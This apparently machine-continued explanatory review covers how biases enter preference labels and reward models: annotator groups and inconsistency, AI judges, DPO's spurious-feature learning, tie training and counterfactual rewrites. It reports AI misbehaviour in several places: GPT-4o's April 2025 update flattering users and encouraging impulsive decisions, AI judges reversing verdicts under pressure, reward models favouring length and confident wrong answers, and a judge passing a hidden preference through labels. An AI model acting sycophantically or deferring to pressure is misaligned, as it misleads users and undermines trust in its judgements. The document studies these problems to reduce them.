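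More data will not help, because there are three observed totals and four unknowns, and a fourth annotator would add one of each. More votes from the same people would only make the totals more precise. Comparing long answers with one another shows which of them is best, but not how they compare with short ones. *BA-DPO* proves that, for any number of annotators and responses, adding a constant c to the quality of every response that has the feature and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged. Even the differences between annotators can be determined only if chains of shared comparisons between a long and a short answer link all the annotators. If Chloe had judged none of the pairs that Ana or Ben judged, her bias relative to theirs would be unknown too.

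Someone therefore has to choose c. With β = 0.5, counting one more unit of the shared lean as quality multiplies the trained policy's odds of giving the long answer by about seven. Ordinary DPO has no bias terms, so it counts the whole shared lean as quality. BA-DPO by default counts almost none of it, which leaves the policy with the reference model's tendencies. On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in length that DPO had caused in the small model, but the votes can't tell us whether that was too much or too little.

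Outside information about a shared bias could come from a few annotators whom we have independent reason to consider impartial, or from counterfactual pairs in which the longer response only adds words that repeat what it has already said. The longer response in such a pair is by construction no better than the shorter one, so a preference for it must be bias.

### When groups of annotators want different things

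Disagreement among annotators is easier to detect than a preference they share, because their votes differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which comments they label as toxic, and that datasets tend to match the views of people who are Western, white, young and college-educated. If a developer recruits mainly from one group, that group's preferences become the majority view in the labels.

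A simulation in *BA-DPO* shows how little a minority may count. The researchers ended each response with a signature and simulated 60 annotators in three equal groups. On average the annotators favoured names coded as Black, but one group leaned the other way. The votes partly cancelled, so that when two responses differed only in the name, the favoured name won about two-thirds of the time. After DPO, the half-billion-parameter model's probability of signing with such a name had risen from 52% to 99%. The dissenting third of the annotators had hardly any effect on the result. (These were planted biases, so the figures say nothing about real people's attitudes to names.)

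Groups may also seem to disagree about values when they have only understood the instructions differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can apply their reading consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the problem. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values might train a separate model for each group when clearer instructions would have been enough.

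Researchers at Stanford ran a small test of whether annotators leave traces of their community even when the conversations have nothing to do with politics or values. They took everyday conversations by participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico from PRISM, a dataset in which people in many countries talked to language models and scored the responses. For each country, they used DPO to train a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter model on about 600 preference pairs. They then compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with the answers people in each country had given.

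None of the four models matched its own country's opinions reliably better than the other countries'. The American and British models did show small but reliable style differences on neutral prompts, in three of 22 measured features. For example, the American model used more colons. But chance alone would produce about one such difference, and a classifier distinguished the two models' outputs with only 53% accuracy.

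The null result on opinions is weak evidence, since the model was tiny and the pairs were few. The differences in style are also hard to interpret. Participants in each country held their own conversations, so the training data differed in prompts and responses as well as labels. Two models trained on the same country's data might also have differed just as much. A better test would have people from each country label the same pairs, and train several models on each set of labels.

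### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. Annotators who have to pick a response may likewise pick one when they have no preference.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a test borrowed from psychology. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They detected the swap in only 18 of 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never detected it. Some praised the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered more than they reported.

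The swap came after the choice, so it does not show that the original label was wrong. The explanation page also displayed one response on its own, so participants may have had a preference but forgotten which of the two unfamiliar texts they had picked. But the result does cast doubt on checking labels by asking annotators for their reasons. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

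A reward model can end up biased even when its labels are chosen at random. Wu flipped half the labels in a training set at random, which leaves no information about preference. The scores of the resulting reward model correlated more strongly with length (0.39) than those of a model trained on the original labels (0.16).

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for missing opinions in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores rather than choices between two responses. The researchers chose them because, unlike most preference datasets, each includes cases where one person rated the same or similar content more than once.

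Researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts, and counted an annotator as inconsistent on a pair if their two scores differed by at least 15 points. Annotators were inconsistent in 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms. For PRISM, the researchers report 20% of 683 cases in their main analysis but 55% of almost 44,000 in a robustness check, so the overall rate there is uncertain. In both datasets, inconsistency was common among ordinary annotators, not limited to a few careless ones.

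Similar prompts may deserve different scores, so the best evidence comes from exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored an identical response from the same model to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant said "Hello", received a standard greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by hand and attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, as with the greeting. Another 14 looked like preferences that people had made up on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as either balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like inattention.

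These proportions describe only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, and they depend on a judgement about which content could support a real preference. A score could also reflect what else was on the screen or how the conversation had gone up to that point.

The wording of a prompt also affected its ratings. PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent, yet 17% of ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. The rate ranged from 5% on a pair about Goldman Sachs to 24% on a pair asking for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the two reactor prompts at 100 and 0.

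### Does filtering remove noise or people?

If some annotators have no real opinions, a developer could drop them. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points. If they are right, a routine clean-up of the data would greatly change what a model learns to refuse, though both figures need some explanation.

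To decide who was inconsistent, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

A value well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the other half. If the two halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, dropping the more inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

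To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a vote, counting any rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, 17 changes would be 11%, and reaching the published 18.6% would require adding both counts, for a total of 28. The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as dropping a random half of the annotators, which might change some verdicts too because five votes on a divisive prompt can easily go either way.

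The bigger problem is that the measure compares ratings of different prompts on one theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who gives 95 to everything that mentions self-injury will look very consistent, while someone who reads the prompts carefully and gives a low rating to a question about which household items to keep out of reach, and a high one to a request for graphic detail, will look inconsistent.

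This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, so filtering out inconsistent annotators removes mostly lenient people. Their apparent leniency might still be just noise. Random ratings average about 50, which looks lenient on prompts that others rate at 90 but strict on prompts that others rate at 5. If the inconsistent annotators are also lenient on mild prompts, they probably hold a different view, and filtering removes that view from the labels.

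The researchers also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Filtering out inconsistent annotators is therefore less likely to remove a particular social group, though it could still remove a viewpoint shared across groups. In the same analysis, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between annotators. It would therefore make more sense to find the themes on which most people's answers are unstable, and rewrite those questions or give them less weight, than to drop annotators altogether.

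Showing each annotator some items twice would measure instability much more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items and estimate that this would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project. They do not determine whether any such filtering or weighting improves the reward model.

### When one annotator's judgement changes

An annotator who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 may have no opinion about greetings, or may have been in a different mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are interested in the second possibility. They suggest that annotators who work for long periods under stress, or who read a great deal of distressing material, may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In their model, if a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a comforting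 response by δ, the share of votes for that response becomes

p = p₀ + f · δ

where p₀ is the share without any such effect. If 20% of labels come from stressed annotators and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a change of state differs from random inconsistency. The shift has a direction, so it does not average out however many labels the developer collects.

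Annotators with the same employer, schedule and material may also shift together in their judgement. Their votes then carry less independent information, although the average shift is no larger. The researchers calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within groups is 0.1, their votes estimate an average only as precisely as those of 48 independent people. Checks on agreement between annotators would miss the problem, because people whose judgement has shifted in the same direction still agree.

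Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that an annotator's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but only companies hold the records needed to test this. The other four are about the finished models. One is that the comforting style should be strongest on prompts about grief or loneliness and weak on factual questions. Another is that models trained by annotators in different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts. To measure this, they propose an audit that gives each model 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, and scores features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how often it validates before suggesting help.

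No data yet support any of this. The evidence of strain on workers comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing responses. The planned pilot study would run the audit on three checkpoints of the open model Tulu 3 to test whether the measurements are reliable. But GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's DPO stage, so even a clear rise in the comforting style at that stage would not be evidence about tired or distressed people. The researchers accept that the pilot cannot identify a cause, and that many things besides annotators' working conditions could make one model warmer than another.

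An experiment on the annotators would be more informative. Researchers could show the same pairs to different people at random points in a working day, so that the mix of prompts does not change with the hour. If the preference for validating responses still rose over the day, the annotators' judgments would have to be changing. Random inconsistency would scatter the labels without producing a trend.

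### Biases of AI judges

Many developers now use an AI judge for some or all of their labels. An AI judge does not get tired, but it has biases of its own. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists biases found in earlier research, including favouring a response for its position in the prompt, its length, or its resemblance to the judge's own writing. The paper also reports that a judge instructed to love a particular animal could pass some of that preference to another model just by labelling sequences of numbers, though the effect was weaker when the judge gave its verdicts as text.

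Wu tested how firmly 15 AI judges held to their choices. Each judge compared two responses and gave its reasons, and Wu then replied as if the judge had chosen the other response. Nine judges almost always corrected Wu, while the other six accepted the false account in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pressed the judge to change it, the median rate of changing was 91% among the 13 models in this comparison.

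These figures don't directly measure errors in training data, since developers usually ask a judge for one verdict and don't argue with it. They do suggest that a second round of questioning could make the labels worse. The judges also held firm in the first test partly because they could see their own reasons. When Wu had them answer with only a letter, one model went along with the mistake 52% of the time, up from under 2%, although six models still caught nearly every mistake.

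When people label the data, their votes at least show how they differ. If a single AI judge labels the whole dataset, the labels give no way to tell its preferences from quality. Adding a second judge helps only if its preferences are different, which is doubtful when both learned from similar data. However, a judge is easy to query again. A developer can swap the order of two responses and discard any verdict that changes, or pad a response and check whether the judge prefers the longer version. Researchers have compared judges with people in this way, using counterfactual pairs.

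Bias can also enter the labels after the judging. Wu recounts how a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI ratings, went unnoticed for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Anyone who had traced a model's strange behavior to these labels could have mistaken the effect of the bug for the AI judge's preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

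The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product also involved user ratings, which are a kind of label. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it explained in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably made the shift worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

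The explanation is plausible and fits what Sharma and colleagues found in preference data. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be even more prone to the problem than annotators' labels, because the person giving the rating is the one being flattered. OpenAI released the update partly because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. The model may not have been biased relative to what those users preferred at the time, but it was biased relative to what people would endorse on reflection.

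But the account is much weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company offered only an "early assessment" that each may have contributed. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it could not show that sycophancy rose when it added the thumbs data. It was also explaining an outcome it already knew, which makes it easy to settle on the most familiar explanation.

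To measure the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have to retrain the update with only that signal removed and compare how sycophantic the two models are. Because the company suspected a combination of changes, it would also need to add only the thumbs signal to the previous version. The published account includes neither comparison.

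## Can correct labels still teach a bias?

Even if annotators check every fact and always pick the better response, a model trained on their choices may learn to write long answers. If a strong model wrote some of the egg answers and a weak model wrote the rest, the strong model's answers may be both more accurate and longer, so most of the chosen responses will be long. Since the labels do not include the reason a response won, training can reinforce accuracy, length or both. It can also reinforce any other trait the better responses share, and a teacher model could pass on its sycophancy this way.

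This is a form of confounding. Quality and a surface feature vary together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The problem lies in the choice of responses, so replacing the annotators would not solve it.

### How DPO divides the credit

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out how DPO divides the credit in a simplified model. They describe each response by a list of numbers, φ, one per feature. Causal features determine how good the response is. Spurious features don't affect quality but may correlate with it in the training data. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ contains one weight per feature and θ·φ is the weighted sum. Training can change the weights but not the features.

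Let Δφ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and let θ̃ be the change in the weights from the reference model. The implicit rewards of the two responses then differ by βθ̃·Δφ, and DPO amounts to a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the feature differences. When the reward differences are small, the curve σ(z) is close to the straight line 1/2 + z/4, and the solution satisfies a simple equation:

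Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ

μ is the average of Δφ, so it shows how much more of each feature the chosen responses have on average. Each entry of the matrix Σ is the average product of two feature differences. The entry for length and accuracy, for example, is positive if the longer response in a pair tends to be more accurate. The diagonal entries are average squared differences, which show how much the responses in a pair typically differ in each feature.

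With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the weight on s comes out as

θ̃_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

Moya and colleagues think spurious features gain weight through two channels, both of which appear in the numerator. The term with μ_s is mean spurious bias, where the chosen responses have more or less of the feature on average than the rejected ones. The term with Σ_cs is correlation leakage, where the feature varies with a causal one and so receives some of the weight that belongs to it. They prove that if μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only when the terms happen to cancel.

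### Why counting long answers is not enough

Suppose that c is accuracy and s is length, measured on scales that make both average squares 1. Let the average product of the two differences be 0.5, and let the chosen responses be ahead on accuracy by 0.6 on average. The weights, in units of 2/β, then depend on how much longer the chosen responses are:

| Average length advantage of chosen responses | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
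|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model learns to prefer short answers when the chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, and even when the chosen responses are slightly longer. This happens because accurate answers in these data tend to be long. If annotators looked only at accuracy, and length rose in proportion to it, the chosen responses would be longer by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A smaller difference implies that annotators preferred the shorter of two equally accurate answers.

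So we can't tell what a model will learn about length from the share of pairs in which the longer response wins, such as the 73% in MultiPref, alone. We also need to know how length and quality vary together. The regression by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to an answer because it accounts for the other features.

### When correct labels leave a bias behind

The example also exposes a gap in the argument, which treats cancellation as a rare exception even though ideal labels produce it. Labels that follow accuracy alone produce a length advantage of 0.3, exactly the value at which the weight on length is zero. This holds in general if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model using only the causal features and the policy can measure all of those features. Logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers the right weights and gives the spurious features zero weight. Correct labels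 therefore leave a lasting bias only if something else also goes wrong.

The main experiment with linear models does not settle whether correct labels can teach a bias. According to its description, the simulated annotators responded to the full feature difference, including the spurious part, so the correct spurious weight was nonzero. In a separate run, the annotators used only the causal features. The spurious weight rose, then gradually fell, but was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps.

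That path makes sense. At the start of training, each feature gains weight in proportion to its average difference, μ. In the example with an advantage of 0.3, length gains half as much weight as accuracy on the first step. If training continues in small steps along the approximate gradient, the weight on length peaks at about 0.12, when the weight on accuracy is 0.37, and then falls back to zero. A developer who stops early keeps part of the bias. Many developers, including Moya and colleagues, train their language models for only a single pass over the data.

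A bias can last even with unlimited training if the model cannot measure quality well. Suppose the true difference in accuracy between two responses has a variance of 1, the model estimates it with an error that also has a variance of 1, and the difference in length equals the true difference in accuracy plus unrelated variation with a variance of 3. If everything is normally distributed, the best guess at the true difference is 0.43 times the model's estimate plus 0.14 times the difference in length. Length gets some weight because it adds information to an imperfect estimate, and that weight would be zero if the estimate had no error.

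Language models are probably often in this position, since a long answer is much easier to detect than a correct one. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, simulates this situation. The labels depended on a hidden quality, and the model received only noisy signs of it alongside the spurious features. Reducing the model's reliance on the spurious features lowered its accuracy on the training distribution from 86.0% to 84.2%, so those features had been useful there.

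In the extreme case, the data never separate the spurious feature from the causal one. In one of the 2026 theory paper's smaller experiments, researchers trained a reward on a handful of items. The spurious feature differed in only one kind of comparison, and there it always differed by the same amount as a causal feature. No number of such comparisons can show which feature mattered, and the learned reward kept some weight on the spurious feature however many the researchers added.

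### More of the same data

Collecting more pairs in the same way makes the estimates of μ and Σ more precise but does not change their true values. Moya and colleagues therefore divide a model's shortfall in deployment into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights imprecisely and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows. The second comes from learning weights that suit the training distribution better than the deployment distribution, and collecting more pairs from the training distribution does not reduce it.

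The spurious weights do no harm as long as the spurious feature stays correlated with quality. That correlation can easily break. For example, a policy can lengthen an answer without improving it. If only the spurious feature's average difference changes, the DPO objective changes by approximately (β/2) · θ̃_s · (μ_s in deployment − μ_s in training).

A test with neural networks supports the claim about data. The researchers passed causal and spurious features through a fixed random network, so that the model could not tell which were which, and trained it on comparisons based on a hidden quality. They then reversed the relation between the spurious features and quality. The model picked the better option only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy stayed about the same as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. But one spurious feature followed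 quality with much less noise than the causal features did, which made the model unusually likely to rely on it.

The most direct evidence that correct labels can bias a language model comes from an experiment by Moya and colleagues, who used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better, and the better hotel was always labeled as preferred. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training pairs. On new pairs of the same kind, the model chose correctly 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the details no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the better hotels had the details that had accompanied worse hotels in training.

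The details and the true quality disagreed in hardly any of the training pairs, so the test was close to the extreme case. The follow-up used a looser relation, in which the details tracked quality with 85% probability and were otherwise random. The same model, now scored by which hotel had the higher implicit reward, was right on 97.8% of ordinary pairs but only 30.5% of reversed ones. Qwen3-4B, a larger model, was right on 12.7% of the reversed pairs in a single run, so it had evidently learned to compare hotels mostly by irrelevant details.

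### Training on ties

If the problem is that quality and length are correlated, a natural remedy is to add pairs without that correlation. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which uses pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and adds the pair to the ordinary DPO data, without changing the loss.

Random labels may seem useless, but they teach the model to be indifferent. Let m be the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in a tie. Averaged over both possible labels, the DPO loss is

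−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is smallest when m = 0. In the linear model, the responses have identical causal features, so the only way to shrink m is to reduce the spurious weights. The random labels add nothing to μ, while the ties increase the spurious feature's average square in Σ. Take the last row of the example, where accuracy and length both had a weight of 0.40. If we add as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, with length differences of the same typical size, the weight on length falls to 0.17 and the weight on accuracy rises to 0.51.

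In the linear experiments, the spurious weights shrank about as much as the theory predicted. In the neural networks, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from about 25% to 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties. For the hotel model, 30% ties raised it from 64% to 87%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 92%. The same number of ties with little contrast in the spurious details raised it to only 77%, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement. In a separate series of runs, even 10% ties added 11 points.

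The follow-up made cleaner ties by copying the winning hotel's description and replacing only the seven irrelevant details. Adding 2,000 of these to the 5,000 ordinary pairs raised accuracy on reversed pairs from 30.5% to 95.3%. In a second task, the safer of two responses always won and usually had more emojis, which the researchers had inserted. Adding ties between a response and a copy with its emojis removed raised accuracy from 71% to 84% on pairs where emoji counts were unrelated to safety. Unlike in the hotel task, accuracy on ordinary pairs fell, from 96.1% to 92.6%.

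### Using ties to find the source

Ties can also measure a bias. A model that ignores a feature should give both responses in a tie the same implicit reward, so the difference m between the two rewards shows how much the model relies on the features that vary. The average of m² was 27.4 for the hotel model trained without ties and 0.48 for the one trained with all 2,000 ties. An average of 27.4 corresponds to a typical difference of about 5, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a more than 99% chance of preferring one of two equally good hotels.

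We can also use m to choose which ties to add. Training on a tie has no effect if m is already zero, and the effect grows as m gets further from zero. When Moya and colleagues added only the 500 hotel ties with the largest differences, accuracy on reversed pairs reached 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

Measuring m directly is better than inferring reliance from accuracy. The researchers also gave the already biased hotel model a further round of training with ties added. Its accuracy on pairs with uninformative details rose from 73% to 87%, but the average of m² also rose, to 32.8, so the model chose better while remaining no less sensitive to the irrelevant details.

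A large m shows that a model relies on a feature, but not whether it learned this from biased labels or from confounded responses. Tie training would reduce the reliance in either case, so its success would not identify the source. Researchers could learn more by asking the original annotators to judge the same ties. If the annotators also favour the long versions, their taste could explain the bias. If they split evenly while the trained model favours the long versions, the confounding in the ordinary pairs or the training objective is a more likely source. The reference model's preference for length would not affect the result, since the implicit reward subtracts it.

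### Who can certify a tie?

The formula for the weights assumes that differences in implicit reward are small, well below 1. Even the egg example needed a difference of 0.85, and the hotel model's typical difference on ties was about 5, so the formula cannot predict how large a language model's bias will be. The experiments suggest that the general pattern still holds when the differences are larger, but the researchers had built the correlation into those experiments themselves.

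The theory also needs a fixed division between features that matter and features that don't. For hotels, the researchers could declare lobby size irrelevant. Length is harder to classify, because extra words may be padding in one answer and a necessary warning in another. Training on a tie between an answer with the warning and one without it would teach the model to disregard useful warnings.

The most serious difficulty is finding a judge who can tell when two responses are equally good. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of b for each unit of extra length. The judge will declare a tie when the longer response is worse by exactly enough to offset the bonus. Training the model to treat such responses as equal pushes its weight on length towards b times its weight on accuracy, which is the judge's bias. Moya and colleagues found that approximate ties work well, but in their linear test the small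 differences in quality were unrelated to the spurious features, which would not be true of a biased judge's errors.

Tie training can still help if the person certifying ties is more careful than the annotators who labelled the ordinary pairs. A developer might collect most labels quickly and pay experts to check a smaller set of ties, which would move the model towards the experts' standard, including any biases they have. This would also work for features nobody had thought of, if those features differed between the tied responses.

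Some methods create ties without asking anyone to compare two good answers. *RRM* (2024) takes two responses written for other prompts and treats them as a tie for the current one. For example, an essay on tax law and a poem are about equally useless as answers to a question about boiling an egg, so a reward model should not prefer the longer one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines similar ties with pairs that differ in a property that should matter, such as factual accuracy. The theory of tie training does not cover ties between unrelated responses, because they usually differ in content as well as style.

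For sycophancy, even making suitable ties is difficult. An editor can make a tie by removing an opening compliment and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. But if the user has said something false, a response that corrects the mistake is better than one that agrees, so the two cannot form a tie. Ties could teach a model to ignore flattery and a deferential tone, but teaching it not to agree with false claims would require ordinary pairs in which the correction is preferred.

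## Where does the reward model depart from the people it imitates?

A reward model can give wrong scores to responses that annotators never read, even when the labels are fair and the developer chose the compared responses well. DPO's implicit reward also has to generalise from the labelled pairs, so it can be wrong in similar ways.

A reward model may depart from the people it imitates because it had too few labels to learn from, because its form cannot fit their preferences, or because it kept biases from the language model it was built on. Each of these errors shows up in a different comparison.

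### Too few labels, the wrong form or the wrong starting point

A reward model fitted to a small sample learns some patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. To check for this, a developer can train several reward models on separate samples collected in the same way and compare them. Errors due to chance differ between samples and shrink as the samples grow. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that scores are also easier to learn when people's preferences are clear-cut and when chains of comparisons connect the responses well.

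More data won't help if no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. Suppose that people compare three egg answers and a different quality decides each comparison, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then converges on the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. If they compared C with A only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, although most people prefer C. Every label is honest, but the developer's choice of pairs determined which preference the reward model would get wrong.

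Differences between annotators can cause a similar problem, since one set of scores has to represent every annotator. Raheja and Pochhi add that votes on pairs are not enough to identify the types of annotator, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

To detect an error of form, a developer can fit a second model to the same pairs, one that reads both responses together and predicts the winner without scoring either, so it can represent cycles. If it predicts held-out choices better than the reward model does, the error probably comes from relying on scores. If it does no better, scores may still be the problem, because a more flexible model needs more data and may not have had enough. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this need for data with a toy example in which K responses do have true scores. The score-based model combines what it learns about a response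 from comparisons with all K − 1 others, while the flexible model learns each pair separately. The upper bound on the flexible model's error is larger by a factor of order √K, or roughly ten for 100 responses.

A good fit is no guarantee that the scores reflect quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model can fit perfectly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The score is then

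r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two sources give to the response. If a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model every rejected one, this score rewards whatever the strong model does more often, including writing at length. The confounding is complete, and no lack of fit warns the developer about it.

The remaining error comes from the language model on which the developer builds the reward model. To find out what a reward model has kept from that language model, developers can train reward models from two different language models on the same pairs. If the two reward models consistently disagree about something, developers can tell that at least one of them must depart from the annotators, without asking the annotators anything.

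### Changing one feature at a time

These comparisons require training new reward models. To find out what an existing one rewards, the obvious method is to compare its average score for responses with and without some feature. But long answers may score well because they contain better information. What we want is the effect of the feature alone,

average effect = E[r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)]

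where the two versions of y are the same in every other respect. Counterfactual pairs are an attempt to produce such versions. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite each response, with an instruction to change one thing and leave everything else alone.

Language models asked to rewrite a text rarely change only the feature they were told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change. If the original has typos, the rewrite scores higher for having none, and anyone comparing the two scores would wrongly attribute that gain to the feature GPT-4o was told to change.

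They fix this by rewriting twice. To test for length, for example, they take a long answer, ask for a short version, and then ask for a long version of the short one. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original. The rewriter has corrected the typos in both, so the correction cancels out.

One example from Reber and colleagues is a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos. A reward model scored it −7.6. A rewrite that starts with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score was still −5.6, so the first letter had no effect. They then added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that start with a vowel. The plain average and the single rewrite both made vowels look increasingly harmful, while the effect estimated from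 the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is plausible for typos but doubtful for length, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer may add facts or mistakes, and one that shortens it may remove some. Reading the rewrites is a good way to check that the feature has changed, but unwanted changes are easier to find in the scores. If only the feature changed, rewriting twice should return the scores to roughly their original values. To test whether the errors cancel, researchers can plant a correlation, as with the typos, and see whether the estimate moves.

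For several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than the plain averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" comes from naive measurement. Some newer reward models even have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used school maths problems, where correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For each problem they had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a lengthened version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often at either length. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was long. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a taste for length, did so less often. (The researchers lengthened each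 answer only once, so mistakes introduced along the way may explain part of the penalty.)

The same five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues opened the correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged.

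Researchers can only test features that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find more by generating possible reasons for a reward model's choices, then filtering them using counterfactual versions of the responses. From 50 pairs of responses, this method identified six candidate biases in one reward model. A reward model can also react to features of the prompt, such as demographic cues that have nothing to do with the task, according to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026).

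### Do people make the same choices?

A reward model that favours lists is not departing from people if they favour lists too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had people judge the same counterfactual pairs as the models. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. GPT-4o made the pairs by double rewriting, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then calculated two figures for each feature:

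skew = share of pairs in which the model picks the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree

Averaged over four reward models and all five features, miscalibration was 39.4%. The models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On average across the features, having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward model's choice (+0.36) and slightly negatively with the human choice (−0.12).

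Structure was the exception. The reward models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, people did so about equally often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Most of that agreement would be expected from the high rates alone. If both sides picked the structured version 89.5% of the time independently, they would disagree on only about 19% of pairs.

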